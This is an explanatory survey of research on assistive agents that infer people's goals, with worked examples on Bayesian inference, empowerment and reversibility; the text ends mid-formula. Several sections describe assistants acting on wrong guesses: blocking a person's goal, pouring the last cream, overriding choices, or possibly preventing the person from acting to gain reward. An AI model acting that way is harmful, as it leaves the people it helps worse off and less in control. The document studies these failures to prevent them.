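# Over-assistance and interference by assistive agents that infer human goals

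## What assistive agents do, and what counts as too much help

An assistive agent, or assistant, is a robot, program or language model meant to help a person reach their own goal. Examples include a robot arm that a disabled user steers with a joystick to eat and a coding tool that completes a programmer's half-written line. Many assistants have to estimate what the person wants from what the person does, which researchers call goal inference. Over-assistance is help that goes further than the person wants, or further than the evidence about their goal supports. Interference occurs when the assistant's actions make the person's goal harder to reach than it would be without them. The two often occur together, but someone who fills in the last clues of your crossword over-assists without getting in your way, and a robot parked in a doorway interferes without helping.

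### Why the assistant has to guess

Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, give two reasons why asking people to state their goals often fails, even though it would be simpler than inferring them. Many goals lie on a continuum (exactly where to set down a cup, how large a bite to cut), and nobody can specify them precisely in words. Earlier studies also suggested that people and robots work together less well when the person has to keep issuing explicit commands.

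Waiting until the goal is obvious also has a drawback, because the help can come too late. To be useful, an assistant has to act early, on a guess. In a feeding experiment by the same group, participants steered a robot arm towards one of three bites of food. An assistant that held back until it was confident about a single bite helped for only 31% of the time on average, and took 29.4 seconds to reach its confidence threshold. By then the participant had already done the hard part, which was turning the fork to point downwards.

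Assistants guess a person's goal in two kinds of setting. In shared control, the person and the assistant steer the same device, as with the feeding arm, and a wrong guess can leave them steering against each other. In a shared workspace, they act separately in the same surroundings. In Javdani and colleagues' gift-wrapping example, a person ties ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamps them, and the two cannot comfortably work on the same box at once. Many papers use "shared autonomy" only for shared control, but Javdani and colleagues use it for both settings.

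### The assistance game

Most research on assistants borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. A building task from *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the four terms needed here. An assistant helps someone build a house in a version of Minecraft, a video game about stacking blocks, but only the builder can see the blueprint. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here the block in each cell of an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, where the two players stand and what they carry. An *action* is one move, such as stepping forward or placing a block. A *policy* assigns a probability to every action in every state. The *reward* is a number that scores each step, here +1 for a block correctly placed or removed and −1 for a mistake. Learning changes the policy to increase the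 expected total reward.

An assistance game is a formal model of helping someone whose goal you do not know. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined it as a game for two players, a human H and a robot R, who receive the same reward:

R(s, a^H, a^R; θ)

Here s is the state, a^H and a^R are the two players' actions, and θ is what the human wants. The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a θ. Both players know the prior probability of each θ, but only the human sees which one was drawn. At each step, both observe the state, act, see the other's action and receive the same reward. The best pair of policies has the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less. The robot's task is to help satisfy the person's desires without adopting them, so if it learns that someone wants coffee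 in the morning, it should make sure they get coffee rather than seek coffee for itself.

An example from the same paper shows when a robot should act on a guess about what a person wants. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. The person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. If the robot's average estimate of θ is one half, 90 of either product has an expected value of 45, while the mixed batch is worth 50 whatever θ is. Making only paperclips has a higher expected value than the mixed batch only if the estimate is above 5/9. If the robot makes 90 paperclips anyway and the true θ is 0.2, the person gets a value of 18, compared with 50 from the mixed batch or 72 from 90 staples.

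People can also mislead the robot by acting as they would if working alone. Before the robot acts, the person makes two items by hand. With θ at 0.52, two paperclips are worth 1.04 and one of each item is worth 1.00, so a person working alone would make two paperclips. But a robot that reads this as a clear preference will make 90 more, worth 46.8. Making one of each is worth 0.04 less at first, but if the robot understands the signal, it will then make items worth 50. Because the person and the robot share the reward, the person has a reason to teach the robot by making one of each.

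Both players' actions appear in the formula, so the reward can in principle depend on who did the work, but in practice it often doesn't. In the Minecraft game, a correct block counts the same whoever places it, so an assistant cannot lose reward by building the part that the person was looking forward to building. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, but warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain reward by preventing the person from acting.

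### Four ways for help to go wrong

*Help toward the wrong goal.* A man takes out flour to make pancakes, and his helper, expecting bread, fetches yeast and heats the oven. Such a mistake often does little more than waste time, but sometimes it prevents the person from reaching their actual goal. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) describes puzzles with doors, keys and gems in which the most efficient plan for the most likely goal makes another goal unreachable.

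An agent can help too much by doing what the person wanted to do themselves. Suppose a father ties the shoelaces of a child who is practising. He has inferred the goal (tied shoes) correctly, or nearly so, and better goal inference of the usual kind would not have stopped him. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin et al., 2020) gives the example of a person in a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could clear a path or carry the person to the far end. Either may be appropriate, and there is no sharp line between assisting someone with a task and doing it for them.

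There is evidence that people mind being helped too much. In the feeding study, more automation made participants faster and reduced their joystick effort, but they felt less in control, and one said that the fully automatic version "made me feel inadequate." *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), a study with 24 participants, likewise found that more goal-directed automation lowered people's sense of being the one acting. It also found that a robot could come close to the best possible performance while preserving that sense, so designers may not have to give up much speed.

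*Obstruction* occurs when a helper gets in a person's way, which can happen even if it knows their goal. For example, a helper that follows a cook around a narrow kitchen may know what is for dinner but still keep blocking the fridge.

*Using up a shared resource.* A helper scrambles the last two eggs, which the cook needed for a cake. Javdani and colleagues describe both this problem and obstruction when they write that a gift-wrapping robot must predict the person's next box to avoid "getting in their way and hogging shared resources." Stepping aside ends an obstruction but does not restore a resource that has been used up.

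### Judging help against no help

All four problems should be measured against the unassisted baseline, which is how well the person does with no assistant. The yeast on the counter matters if the pancakes take longer than they would have if the cook had worked alone. Two people in one kitchen always bump into each other a little, but the cook may still finish sooner than she would by herself. The eggs are a loss only if she would have used them, and tying the child's shoelaces is a loss only if the child would otherwise have practiced tying them.

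The comparison is easy to compute for tasks with a clear end. In *NOPA*, a study of simulated household helpers, Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023) divide the number of steps a person needs alone by the number needed with the helper, then subtract 1. A score of 0 means the helper made no difference, 1 means the job took half as many steps, and a negative score means the person would have needed fewer steps alone.

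An assistant that fails to help needs a different remedy from one that gets in the way. Laidlaw and colleagues' first Minecraft assistant, trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, failed to help. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong and earned negative reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. A simulated builder placed or broke about 203 blocks with this assistant and about 200 alone, a difference within the margin of error, and completed about the same share of the house. Their improved assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the builder's total to 158 blocks.

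The other case comes from *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (Du, Lyu and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated chores in which a helper must work out what its partner needs. In one chore, a child-sized character carries objects to a high place. The character delivered 28% of the objects alone, 26% with a helper driven by GPT-4o, a vision-language model, and 33% with a helper that chose its plans at random. Du, Lyu and colleagues explain that the GPT-4o helper could not tell which objects were wanted, so it followed its partner around, carried nothing and sometimes blocked the way. A helper that carried nothing but stayed out of the way would have left the score at 28%. The drop is small, perhaps two or three objects over twelve test runs, and on its own could be chance. In a chore with obstacles between the rooms, the same helper raised deliveries from 7% to 40%.

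In a similar case from shared control, *AvE* pairs imperfect simulated pilots with a software copilot in a moon-landing game. A pilot that often repeated its previous action landed 11.9% of the time alone and 38.4% with an ordinary copilot. A pilot that chose a wrong action 30% of the time did worse with the copilot, falling from 11.6% to 8.5%. An experiment that only compared copilots with each other would not have shown that this one made the second pilot worse.

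Some researchers use a stricter test and ask whether a person and an AI together beat the better of the two working separately. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a review that pools many experiments, found that on average the pair beat the person alone but did not pass this stricter test. In one task, spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. The stricter test is the right one for deciding whether to hand a job to a machine, but the comparison with the person alone is the relevant one for harm to the person helped, and in the hotel review task people gained 14 points by that measure.

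The unassisted baseline is weak because experimenters mostly measure it by speed and success rates. The father with the shoelaces does well every time by those measures. *Developing Computational Models of Social Assistance to Guide Socially Assistive Robots* (2019) proposes that people keep their sense of autonomy when the amount of help matches the amount they need, and lose some of it when they get too little or too much. That seems plausible, but the paper leaves the hypothesis for later testing. Experimenters will undercount this kind of over-assistance until they routinely ask people what they wanted to do themselves.

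### The four doors

Du and colleagues open *AvE* with a toy example. A robot controls four doors, A, B, C and D, and a person wants to go through C. The robot watches the person, infers that they want B and opens it, so they still cannot go through C.

The robot could instead ignore what the person wants and open doors to increase the number of different places they can reach. Door A adds nothing because it is too small for the person to fit through. Door D leads to the same place as door C, so it adds nothing once C is open. The robot therefore opens B and C. Counting the starting place, the person can now reach three places, including the one behind C.

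This count gives a first, informal idea of empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions can determine what happens next. Researchers take the logarithm of the count, commonly to base 2, so that each doubling of the options adds one bit. (The formal definition also covers actions whose results are uncertain.) If all four doors start shut, the possibilities include these:

| Doors open | Places the person can reach | Empowerment in bits | Can they get where they want? |
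|---|---|---|---|
| None, or A only | 1 | log2 1 = 0 | No |
| B only | 2 | log2 2 = 1 | No |
| C only, or C and D | 2 | log2 2 = 1 | Yes |
| B and C | 3 | log2 3 = 1.58 | Yes |
| All four | 3 | log2 3 = 1.58 | Yes |

Opening only door B scores the same as opening only door C, although this person needs C and has no use for B. The method works here because the robot can open both doors. If it could open only one, the count would give it no reason to prefer C, and even a mediocre guess about the person's goal would be better than none.

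The robot that opened B did no harm compared with the unassisted baseline, since C was already shut and stayed shut. But if C had been open at the start and the mechanism shut it whenever B opened, a robot that opened B would have taken away the one place the person wanted, which is interference. On the project's web page, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues argue that an assistant guided by empowerment avoids blocking people because blocking lowers their empowerment. That holds when the robot removes a place without making another reachable. Here the person can reach two places both before and after the robot acts, so their empowerment stays at one bit even though they lose their goal.

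## How an assistant becomes confident of the wrong goal

In the four-doors example, a robot watched someone who wanted door C and inferred that they wanted door B. Many assistants infer goals with Bayes' rule, which revises the probability of each possible goal after every action the person takes. The rule is mathematically sound, but it relies on a model of the person. If that model contains a false assumption, which researchers call misspecification, watching for longer can make the assistant more certain of a goal the person does not have.

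### From actions to probabilities

The assistant starts with a candidate goal set, the list of goals it considers possible. Each goal g has a prior, P(g), which is its probability before the person acts. The assistant also needs a likelihood, P(a | s, g), which is the probability that someone who wants g would take action a in state s.

The likelihood usually comes from the Boltzmann model, also known as the noisily rational model, which assumes that people choose better actions more often than worse ones. For a single action, it is

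P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q_g(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q_g(s, a′))

Here Q_g(s, a) is the value of action a to someone who wants g (for example, minus the number of steps left after taking it), and the sum covers every action a′ available to the person. The number β sets how closely behaviour follows value. At β = 0 the person acts at random whatever their goal, and as β grows the person comes closer to always choosing the action with the highest value.

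After the actions a_1 to a_t, Bayes' rule gives each goal its posterior, or revised probability:

P(g | a_1 … a_t) = P(g) × P(a_1 | s_1, g) × … × P(a_t | s_t, g) / Z

Z is the sum of the same product over all the goals on the list, and dividing by it makes their probabilities add up to 1. The assistant then either picks the action with the best average result, weighting each goal by its posterior, or helps with the most probable goal.

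Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* that dividing by Z makes an assistant treat behaviour as evidence about which goal on its list is correct, without testing whether any of them is.

### Three steps along an aisle

Suppose a worker stands in a storeroom aisle. Shelf B is at the far left, shelf A is three steps to the right, and shelf C is further right. The worker wants something from C, but the assistant's list contains only A and B, each with a prior of one half.

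At each moment the worker can step left or right. Stepping towards a goal rather than away from it leaves two fewer steps to go, so the values of the two actions differ by 2. With β at about 0.69, the Boltzmann formula gives the step towards the goal a probability of 0.8 and the step away 0.2.

The worker takes three steps to the right. The probability of these steps is 0.8³ = 0.512 under A and 0.2³ = 0.008 under B, so the odds are 64 to 1 in favor of A. The posterior probability of A is 0.512 / 0.520, or 98.5%.

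If the list had included C, the same three steps would have been just as likely under C as under A. With a prior of one third for each shelf, A and C would each have had a posterior of 0.512 / 1.032, or 49.6%, and B would have had 0.8%.

The mistake doesn't correct itself when the worker reaches A and keeps walking. Every step beyond A leads away from both A and B, so it has a likelihood of 0.2 under each. The odds stay at 64 to 1, and the assistant with the short list still gives A a probability of 98.5% however far the worker goes. The walk has become very improbable under both goals, but dividing by Z hides that.

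### When acting beats waiting

Suppose that, after the worker's third step, the assistant gets a chance to set up a ladder at A. If the worker wants A, this saves them 2 steps. If they want anything else, the ladder blocks the aisle and the detour costs them 20. With p as the probability of A, acting has an expected value of p × gain − (1 − p) × loss. Waiting has a value of zero, so acting is better when

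p > loss / (gain + loss)

With these numbers, the threshold is 20/22, or about 91%. The assistant with two goals on its list gives A a probability of 98.5%, so it expects the ladder to save 1.7 steps on average. It sets the ladder up, which adds 20 steps to the worker's task. If C were also on the list, the assistant would expect the ladder to add 9.1 steps on average, so it would wait.

The threshold depends on how much a mistake hurts compared with how much a success helps. If the ladder added only 2 steps to the worker's task when the assistant was wrong, 50% confidence would be enough, and an overconfident assistant would do little damage. The rule also ignores the value of waiting. In the storeroom, one more step will often show whether the worker stops at A, so a careful assistant should be more than 91% confident before acting. But waiting can also make help less useful, as in Javdani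 and colleagues' feeding study, where people had done the hard part before help arrived.

### Goals missing from the list, and lists that are too long

*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) reports the same kind of false certainty in a simulated robot arm. The robot's list of possible goals had one green goal and one purple goal, and the researchers gave it an efficient path to a red goal that was not on the list. The path fitted green slightly better than purple, and the probability of green quickly rose to 1. A rule that divided control according to this probability would have left the person with no control.

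The list may lack something the person cares about rather than a place. Bobu and colleagues (2018) describe a robot arm that carries a cup too close to someone, who pushes it away. The robot can represent distance from the table but not distance from people. Her push also changes the height of the cup, so the robot concludes that she wants it nearer the table. The researchers recorded 12 people correcting a real arm and found that even when people were correcting something the robot could not represent, their pushes often caused noticeable changes in things it could represent.

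Making the list of goals longer is not a reliable remedy, because behaviour cannot separate goals that call for the same behaviour. If there were ten shelves beyond A, the three steps to the right would leave A with a probability of no more than 1 in 11, and the assistant would not set up the ladder even for a worker who wanted A. Du and colleagues found that a simulated helper did worse with every square of a grid on its list than with only two. An assistant can sometimes avoid this problem by choosing an action that helps with several goals at once, but it can put the ladder in only one place at a time.

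A longer list of possible goals also makes an assistant's errors harder to notice. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, warn that the more goals a robot can represent, the more likely it is that a wrong one will explain the person's behaviour fairly well and that the robot will treat the remaining mismatch as noise. The robot then needs much more input, and more varied input, to detect that no single goal explains everything.

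### A wrong value of β

Even with a complete list, the assistant can learn too fast or too slowly if its β does not match the person. In the storeroom, with A and B equally likely at the start, β has these effects:

| β | Probability of a step towards the goal | How much one step multiplies the odds | Steps needed to pass 91% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 1.2 | 12 |
| 0.69 | 0.80 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 55 | 1 |

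At β = 2, if a worker who wants A absent-mindedly takes one step to the left, the assistant becomes 98% confident that the worker wants B. At β = 0.1, a worker who walks straight to A arrives long before the assistant is ready to help.

Designers often fix β in advance, and Zurek and colleagues report that earlier methods for shared control typically set it to 1. But the effect of any β depends on the scale of the Q values it multiplies, so doubling every Q and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged. The right β also varies between users. With a setting that fits a practised joystick user, the assistant will treat a beginner's slips as intentional.

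### People whose mistakes lean one way

The Boltzmann model allows for mistakes but assumes that the worse an action is, the less often a person takes it. Many human mistakes are more systematic than that. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a short-sighted person in a grid with a large reward at the top and a much smaller one at the bottom. The person looks at most four moves ahead, sees only the reward at the bottom and goes there. An observer using the Boltzmann model would conclude that the bottom reward is worth nearly as much as the top one. In simulations, the paper found that wrong assumptions about how a person makes choices damaged inference far more than the person's irrationality did. Some biases made preferences easier to infer, provided the observer knew about them.

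Nobody has a perfect model of human behaviour, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give two answers in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They study an observer that describes what a person wants with a set of numbers, θ, and estimates θ by finding the values that make the recorded behaviour most likely.

Their discouraging result is that, when actions can vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce a large error in the estimate of θ. For any recorded behaviour and any assumed model, they construct a hypothetical person who acts almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, yet the squared error in the estimate of that person's θ is more than half the largest possible. The construction is contrived, because the person departs from the model only at the exact actions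 that the observer recorded.

The encouraging result rules out such constructions with an extra condition, strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward has made some action less likely, raising it further must not make that action more likely again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for instance, does not switch to vanilla when the chocolate improves. Under that condition,

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E_s[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

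The left side is the average squared distance between the estimate θ̃ and the truth θ*. On the right, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It compares how the person acts (π*) with how the model expects them to act (π̃), averaged over the situations the person actually encounters. The constant c is larger when behaviour distinguishes more sharply between different values of θ. A better model of the person therefore tightens the limit on the error. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation problem where the condition fails.

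Their experiments mostly support the encouraging result. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal worth more. Each move had a 30% chance of going astray. Some of the simulated people underestimated that chance and continued to the goal when the waypoint was the better choice. Others were short-sighted and stopped at the waypoint too readily. An observer who assumes neither bias will overestimate the goal's value in the first case and underestimate it in the second. But small differences between real and assumed behaviour produced only small errors in the estimate.

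Hong and colleagues also recorded 10 people playing the moon-landing game, in which the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad. The players didn't allow enough for gravity and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the assumed model from near-perfect flying towards the way people really flew, the estimate of the pad's position improved. They knew which way to shift it because they had already built a model from the players' own flights. A designer still trying to understand the users cannot be sure that each revision moves in the right direction.

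This result is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. First, the limit on error covers the estimate of θ but not the help based on it, and Hong and colleagues note that in some environments a tiny disagreement about rewards leads to a large loss. Second, the analysis assumes that the person's true θ is among the values the observer considers. The worker on the way to C doesn't meet that assumption, so a better model of how people walk would not help that worker.

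### People who change their minds or are still finding out

Javdani and colleagues, like many others, assume that a person's goal stays fixed throughout a task. Suppose the worker sets out for A, but after three steps remembers needing something from B and turns round. One step back reduces the odds for A from 64 to 1 to 16 to 1. The probability of A is still 94.1%, so if the assistant first has the chance to set up the ladder at this point, it will do so at A while the worker is walking away. B passes the threshold only after the fifth step back. The longer someone has pursued the old goal, the longer the correction takes, because the formula gives old evidence the same weight as new. An assistant can let old evidence fade, but then it also loses useful evidence about everyone who has not changed their mind.

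People may also act inconsistently because they do not yet know what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this with a set of slot machines. In each round the person chooses a machine, but a robot can override the choice and play a different one. Only the person sees whether the machine pays out, so the robot has to work out which machine is best from the person's choices alone.

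Their experiments used simulated people, four machines and 50 rounds, with a payout worth 1. The researchers trained one robot for each simulated strategy and another robot on the false assumption that the person already knew the best machine and only occasionally slipped. The table shows the change in total payout compared with no assistance:

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot with the correct model | Robot that assumes the person already knows |
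|---|---|---|
| Best machine so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Same machine after a win, another after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each machine as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Machines that could plausibly pay well, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Close to the best possible strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five cases, the robot with the false assumption left the person worse off than having no robot. In a separate test with only five choices to learn from, the same assumption produced worse estimates for three of the five strategies than ignoring the person and keeping the prior.

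All of these people were simulated, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge as a significant limitation. Real users might suffer less than the simulated ones, because the one strategy with which the false assumption still helped is one that other researchers have used to model how people behave in such games. But even a robot designed to account for the person's learning can still do harm. A robot trained for the near-best strategy in the bottom row lowered the payout for four of the five simulated learners.

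Chan and colleagues also prove that a person and a robot can keep each other from finding the better option. Suppose there are two slot machines, and the person knows the average payout of only one. The person has bad luck with the unknown machine and goes back to the known one. The robot always plays the person's most frequent choice, so it plays the known machine too. The person then learns nothing more about the unknown machine and so never has a reason to ask for it, even if it is better.

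### Reactions to the assistant

An assistant's own actions can also distort the evidence about a person's goal. Some shared-control methods save computation by inferring the goal only from the arm's starting and current positions, but the robot has helped move the arm. If its current estimate is that the person wants the left cup, it moves the arm left, and the new position then counts as evidence for that cup. Javdani and colleagues avoid this feedback loop by computing the likelihood from the person's joystick commands alone.

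Their method still assumes that people choose those commands as if the robot were not helping, which is often false. Suppose the storeroom assistant has left a trolley to the left of a worker who wants B, and the quickest way round it begins with a step to the right. The worker would now step right whether they wanted A or B, so the step should not change the odds. But an assistant that ignores the trolley gives the step a likelihood of only 0.2 under B, and counts it as four-to-one evidence for A. People can also change their behaviour to teach the assistant, like the person who made one paperclip and one staple to show a robot that they had no strong preference. An assistant that expects people to behave as they would alone will misread that too.

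### "None of these" and lower confidence

A designer can try to account for a missing goal by adding a catch-all, "none of these", to the list. The designer then has to decide how probable the catch-all is at the start and how someone with an unlisted goal would behave. In the storeroom example, suppose the catch-all has a prior of 10%, A and B have 45% each, and a person with an unlisted goal is equally likely to step left or right.

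After three steps to the right, A now has a probability of 93.5% instead of 98.5%. That is still above the threshold, so the assistant puts up the ladder. But the assistant no longer stays certain if the worker walks past A. The probability of A falls to 87% one step beyond it, and after four steps "none of these" is the most probable answer, at 68%.

With a prior of 20%, the assistant would stay below its threshold at the third step, and the worker would avoid the detour. But a worker who wanted A would then arrive at the shelf with no ladder. No setting avoids both errors, because the two workers behave identically up to that point.

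Instead of adding an option, the assistant can estimate β separately for each goal and treat a low value as a sign that the goal does not explain the behaviour. Zurek and colleagues use an estimate of this form:

β = t × k / (2 × excess cost)

Here t is the number of time steps so far and k is the number of quantities the person controls at once. The excess cost is how much worse the path so far, completed in the best possible way, is than the best path from the start. They add a small constant to the excess so that a perfect path does not make β infinite. In their test with the red goal, the estimate stayed low for both green and purple, and the robot would have left the person in full control. The robot can then ask for a few demonstrations of the new task and add it to the list.

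In the storeroom, the worker's first three steps are all towards A. This looks like perfect behaviour for someone who wants A, so even with this method the assistant's confidence in A is as high as it can be. After three more steps, only half of the six have been towards A, which is what someone wandering at random might do. The best estimate of β is then 0 for both A and B, so the assistant can tell that neither goal explains the walk. That is better than staying at 98.5% indefinitely, but it comes too late to prevent the mistake with the ladder.

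In the robot-arm study of 2018, Bobu and colleagues tested a version of this idea with people. For each push, the robot compared the force the person used with the smallest force that would have produced the same change in the things it could represent. If a much smaller force would have been enough, the person probably meant something else, so the robot learned little from the push. Twelve participants corrected an arm carrying a cup, sometimes for a fault the robot could represent (the cup was too high) and sometimes for one it could not (the cup was tilted). When the cup was tilted, this cautious robot stayed significantly closer to the desired path than one that learned from every push. When the cup was too high, the two robots did not differ significantly. Participants also agreed that the cautious robot made fewer unwanted changes. They did not rate it significantly higher for completing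 the task as they wanted, which is unsurprising because it avoided learning the wrong lesson but still could not represent tilt.

A low estimate of β can also mean that the person is clumsy, and the assistant then withdraws help from someone who may need it most. How the assistant should act when confidence is low is a separate decision. Bobu and colleagues (2020) suggest that a robot sharing a task might stop and ask, while one working close to a person might ignore a correction it cannot explain and continue as planned. Ignoring the correction keeps the robot from learning a wrong goal, but a person who pushes a robot away has good reason to object if it continues.

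### Asking the person

The storeroom assistant could ask, "Do you want A?" With C on its list, it would otherwise wait and save no steps. A truthful answer lets it set up the ladder in the 49.6% of cases where that helps, which saves about one step on average. The question is worth asking if answering it takes the worker less effort than one step.

With only A and B on the list, the assistant expects to save 1.66 steps by acting at once and 1.97 by asking first. Asking adds only about 0.3 of a step, so even a brief interruption seems not worthwhile. With the fuller list, asking is expected to save about 10 steps more than acting. An overconfident assistant therefore asks too rarely when an answer would be most useful. As a safeguard, the designer can require the assistant to ask before any action that would be hard to undo, however probable it considers the goal.

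The assistant's question also needs an open option, because "A or B?" gives the worker no way to say C. People tire of questions, and Javdani and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people find it frustrating when a system treats them as an oracle. A robot can also learn about the person's goal without asking, by moving its arm to a place where different goals would call for clearly different commands, but this takes the arm away from where the person was trying to move it.

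Sometimes the person has no answer to give, like Chan and colleagues' learners at the slot machines. In one variant of that experiment, the robot moved first in each round and could either play a machine or let the person choose. The trained robot began by trying the machines evenly, so that the person could see what each one paid. It then watched which machine the person chose and played that one for the remaining rounds. Because the early rounds may go to machines that pay badly, this method suits choices that a person can try and abandon with little loss.

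## Blocking the way and using up what the person needs

A wrong guess about what someone wants does no harm until the assistant acts on it. In a shared workspace, acting usually means moving objects, which stay where the assistant put them even if its guess later changes. A misplaced object can block the person from reaching their goal, and pouring, cutting or cooking can't be undone.

### A person shut in by blocks

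Du and colleagues built a simple simulation in which an assistant can block the goal of the person it is helping. A simulated person crosses a grid toward a goal cell, always taking the step that brings them closer. The blocks around them are too heavy for them to move, but the assistant can move a block into any adjacent free cell. The assistant can see the person and the blocks but not the goal.

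The person starts either in the centre of the grid, with a block on each of the four sides, or in a corner, where two blocks shut them in. The researchers ran 100 trials with randomly placed goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not reached the goal within 1,000 steps.

One kind of assistant inferred the goal from the person's actions. Its candidate goals were either two that included the true goal, two that did not, or every cell on the grid. Another kind ignored the goal and tried to raise the person's empowerment, which it estimated by simulating 1,000 sequences of moves and counting the different arrangements of person and blocks that resulted. A version that needed less computation measured how widely the results were spread instead of counting them. For comparison, Du and colleagues also included an assistant that knew the goal.

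| Assistant | Centre: success | Centre: mean steps | Corner: success | Corner: mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 | 100% | 4.1 |
| Infers it, two candidates, true goal included | 100% | 2.57 | 100% | 4.35 |
| Infers it, two candidates, true goal missing | 55% | 3.3 | 92% | 4.51 |
| Infers it, every cell a candidate | 50% | 2.27 | 90% | 4.35 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.8 | 100% | 5.24 |
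| Empowerment, cheaper version | 100% | 6.71 | 99% | 8.79 |

Goal inference worked better than the empowerment assistant when its list of possible goals was short and correct. The person reached the goal every time and, from the centre, took about half as many steps. When the list was wrong or included every cell, about half of the trials from the centre failed. Fewer trials failed from the corner, probably because the assistant had only two blocks to misplace. The empowerment assistant that needed less computation failed once, because it blocked the goal, which also caused the other failures.

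The step counts leave out failed trials, so the figure of 2.27 for the longest list covers only the half of the trials that succeeded. Whether the slower but more reliable empowerment assistant is better depends on how many steps a failure counts as and how often the list lacks the true goal. If a failure counts as 20 steps, the assistant with two candidates does better on average from the centre unless its list lacks the true goal more than 27% of the time. If a failure counts as the full 1,000 steps, the empowerment assistant does better once the list lacks the true goal more than 0.5% of the time.

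### How the deadlock arises

Suppose the goal is two cells to the right of the person, just behind the right-hand block. The assistant is mistaken or unsure about the goal and pushes that block one cell to the right, which opens a way out but covers the goal. The person steps into the gap, cannot get any closer and waits. The assistant learns from the person's moves, so once the person stops moving, the probabilities it assigns to each goal stay the same. It therefore has no reason to push the block again, and they remain stuck until the trial ends.

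A person's waiting can be informative, though, if the assistant treats it as an action. If the worker in the storeroom aisle can step left, step right or stand still, and β is 0.69, the Boltzmann model predicts that a worker with a clear path to their goal stands still with probability 2/7. A worker whose goal is under a block directly ahead can only stand still or walk away, and stands still with probability 2/3. Each moment of waiting therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the covered goal by 7/3. Five such moments multiply them by about 69, which would outweigh the 64-to-1 odds that misled the assistant.

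This only works if the covered goal is on the list. If it isn't, the odds don't change, as when the worker walked past shelf A. The deadlock should therefore be easier to prevent when every cell is a candidate than when the true goal is missing. A reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues asked how the goal-inference assistant updated its probabilities, and the published description of the experiment gives no formula. It is therefore hard to tell how many of the failures with the longest list came from goal inference in general and how many from the particular update method used.

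Du and colleagues point out that switching to empowerment would end the deadlock, because taking the block off the goal gives the person one more place to go. A designer could also have the assistant undo its last move if the person stops right after it. Both remedies use the person's lack of progress as a signal and don't require the assistant to know the person's goal.

### Help that fails and help that harms

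Du and colleagues did not report how the person did without an assistant. In both starting positions, blocks close off every way out, so the person would presumably never reach the goal alone. Compared with that, even the assistant with a 50% success rate helped. The assistants failed in many trials, but the experiment does not show that anyone would have been better off without one.

The researchers chose these positions because trapped people need help most. To measure interference, they would also have needed trials in which the person could get out alone. An assistant that puts a block on the goal when the person has a clear path turns a certain success into a failure. The setting also favours the empowerment assistant. Another reviewer noted that in this grid, being able to reach more places directly improves the person's chance of reaching the goal, which may not be true where there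 are hazards.

### The last carton of cream

Nothing in the grid gets used up, so the assistant could in principle correct every mistake. Kitchens are less forgiving. Suppose a cook is frying onions, either for soup or for a tart, and both recipes need the only carton of cream in the house. She makes soup more often, so her helper gives soup a probability of 80%. In fact she is making the tart. The helper has several ways to save her time, in minutes:

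| What the helper does | If she is making soup | If she is making the tart | Average at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brings the cream to the counter | saves 2 | saves 2 | saves 2 |
| Sets out soup bowls | saves 1 | costs 1 | saves 0.6 |
| Pours the cream into the soup pot | saves 3 | costs 30 | costs 3.6 |

If she is making the tart, she only has to put the bowls away. But if the helper has poured the cream, she has to go to the shop. By the threshold from the storeroom example, the helper should be more than 91% sure she is making soup before it pours. That threshold compares pouring with doing nothing, but the helper could also bring her the carton. Pouring is better than bringing the carton only if the helper is more than 97% sure she is making soup, and it then saves her at most one more minute.

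If the shop is shut, she has to go without the tart that evening. If there is a second carton in the fridge, the same mistake costs her little more than the price of the cream. Whether an action is reversible therefore depends on the remaining supply as well as the action, so an assistant needs to keep track of both.

The threshold will not protect the cook if the tart is missing from the helper's list. A rule to ask before using up the last of anything would protect her, because the helper can see that there is only one carton without knowing what she is cooking. With this rule, the helper will occasionally ask when its guess was already right, which takes a minute of the cook's time.

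Formal accounts of assistance can include both kinds of loss. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, measure a home robot against the unassisted baseline:

benefit of the robot = ΔV − ΔC

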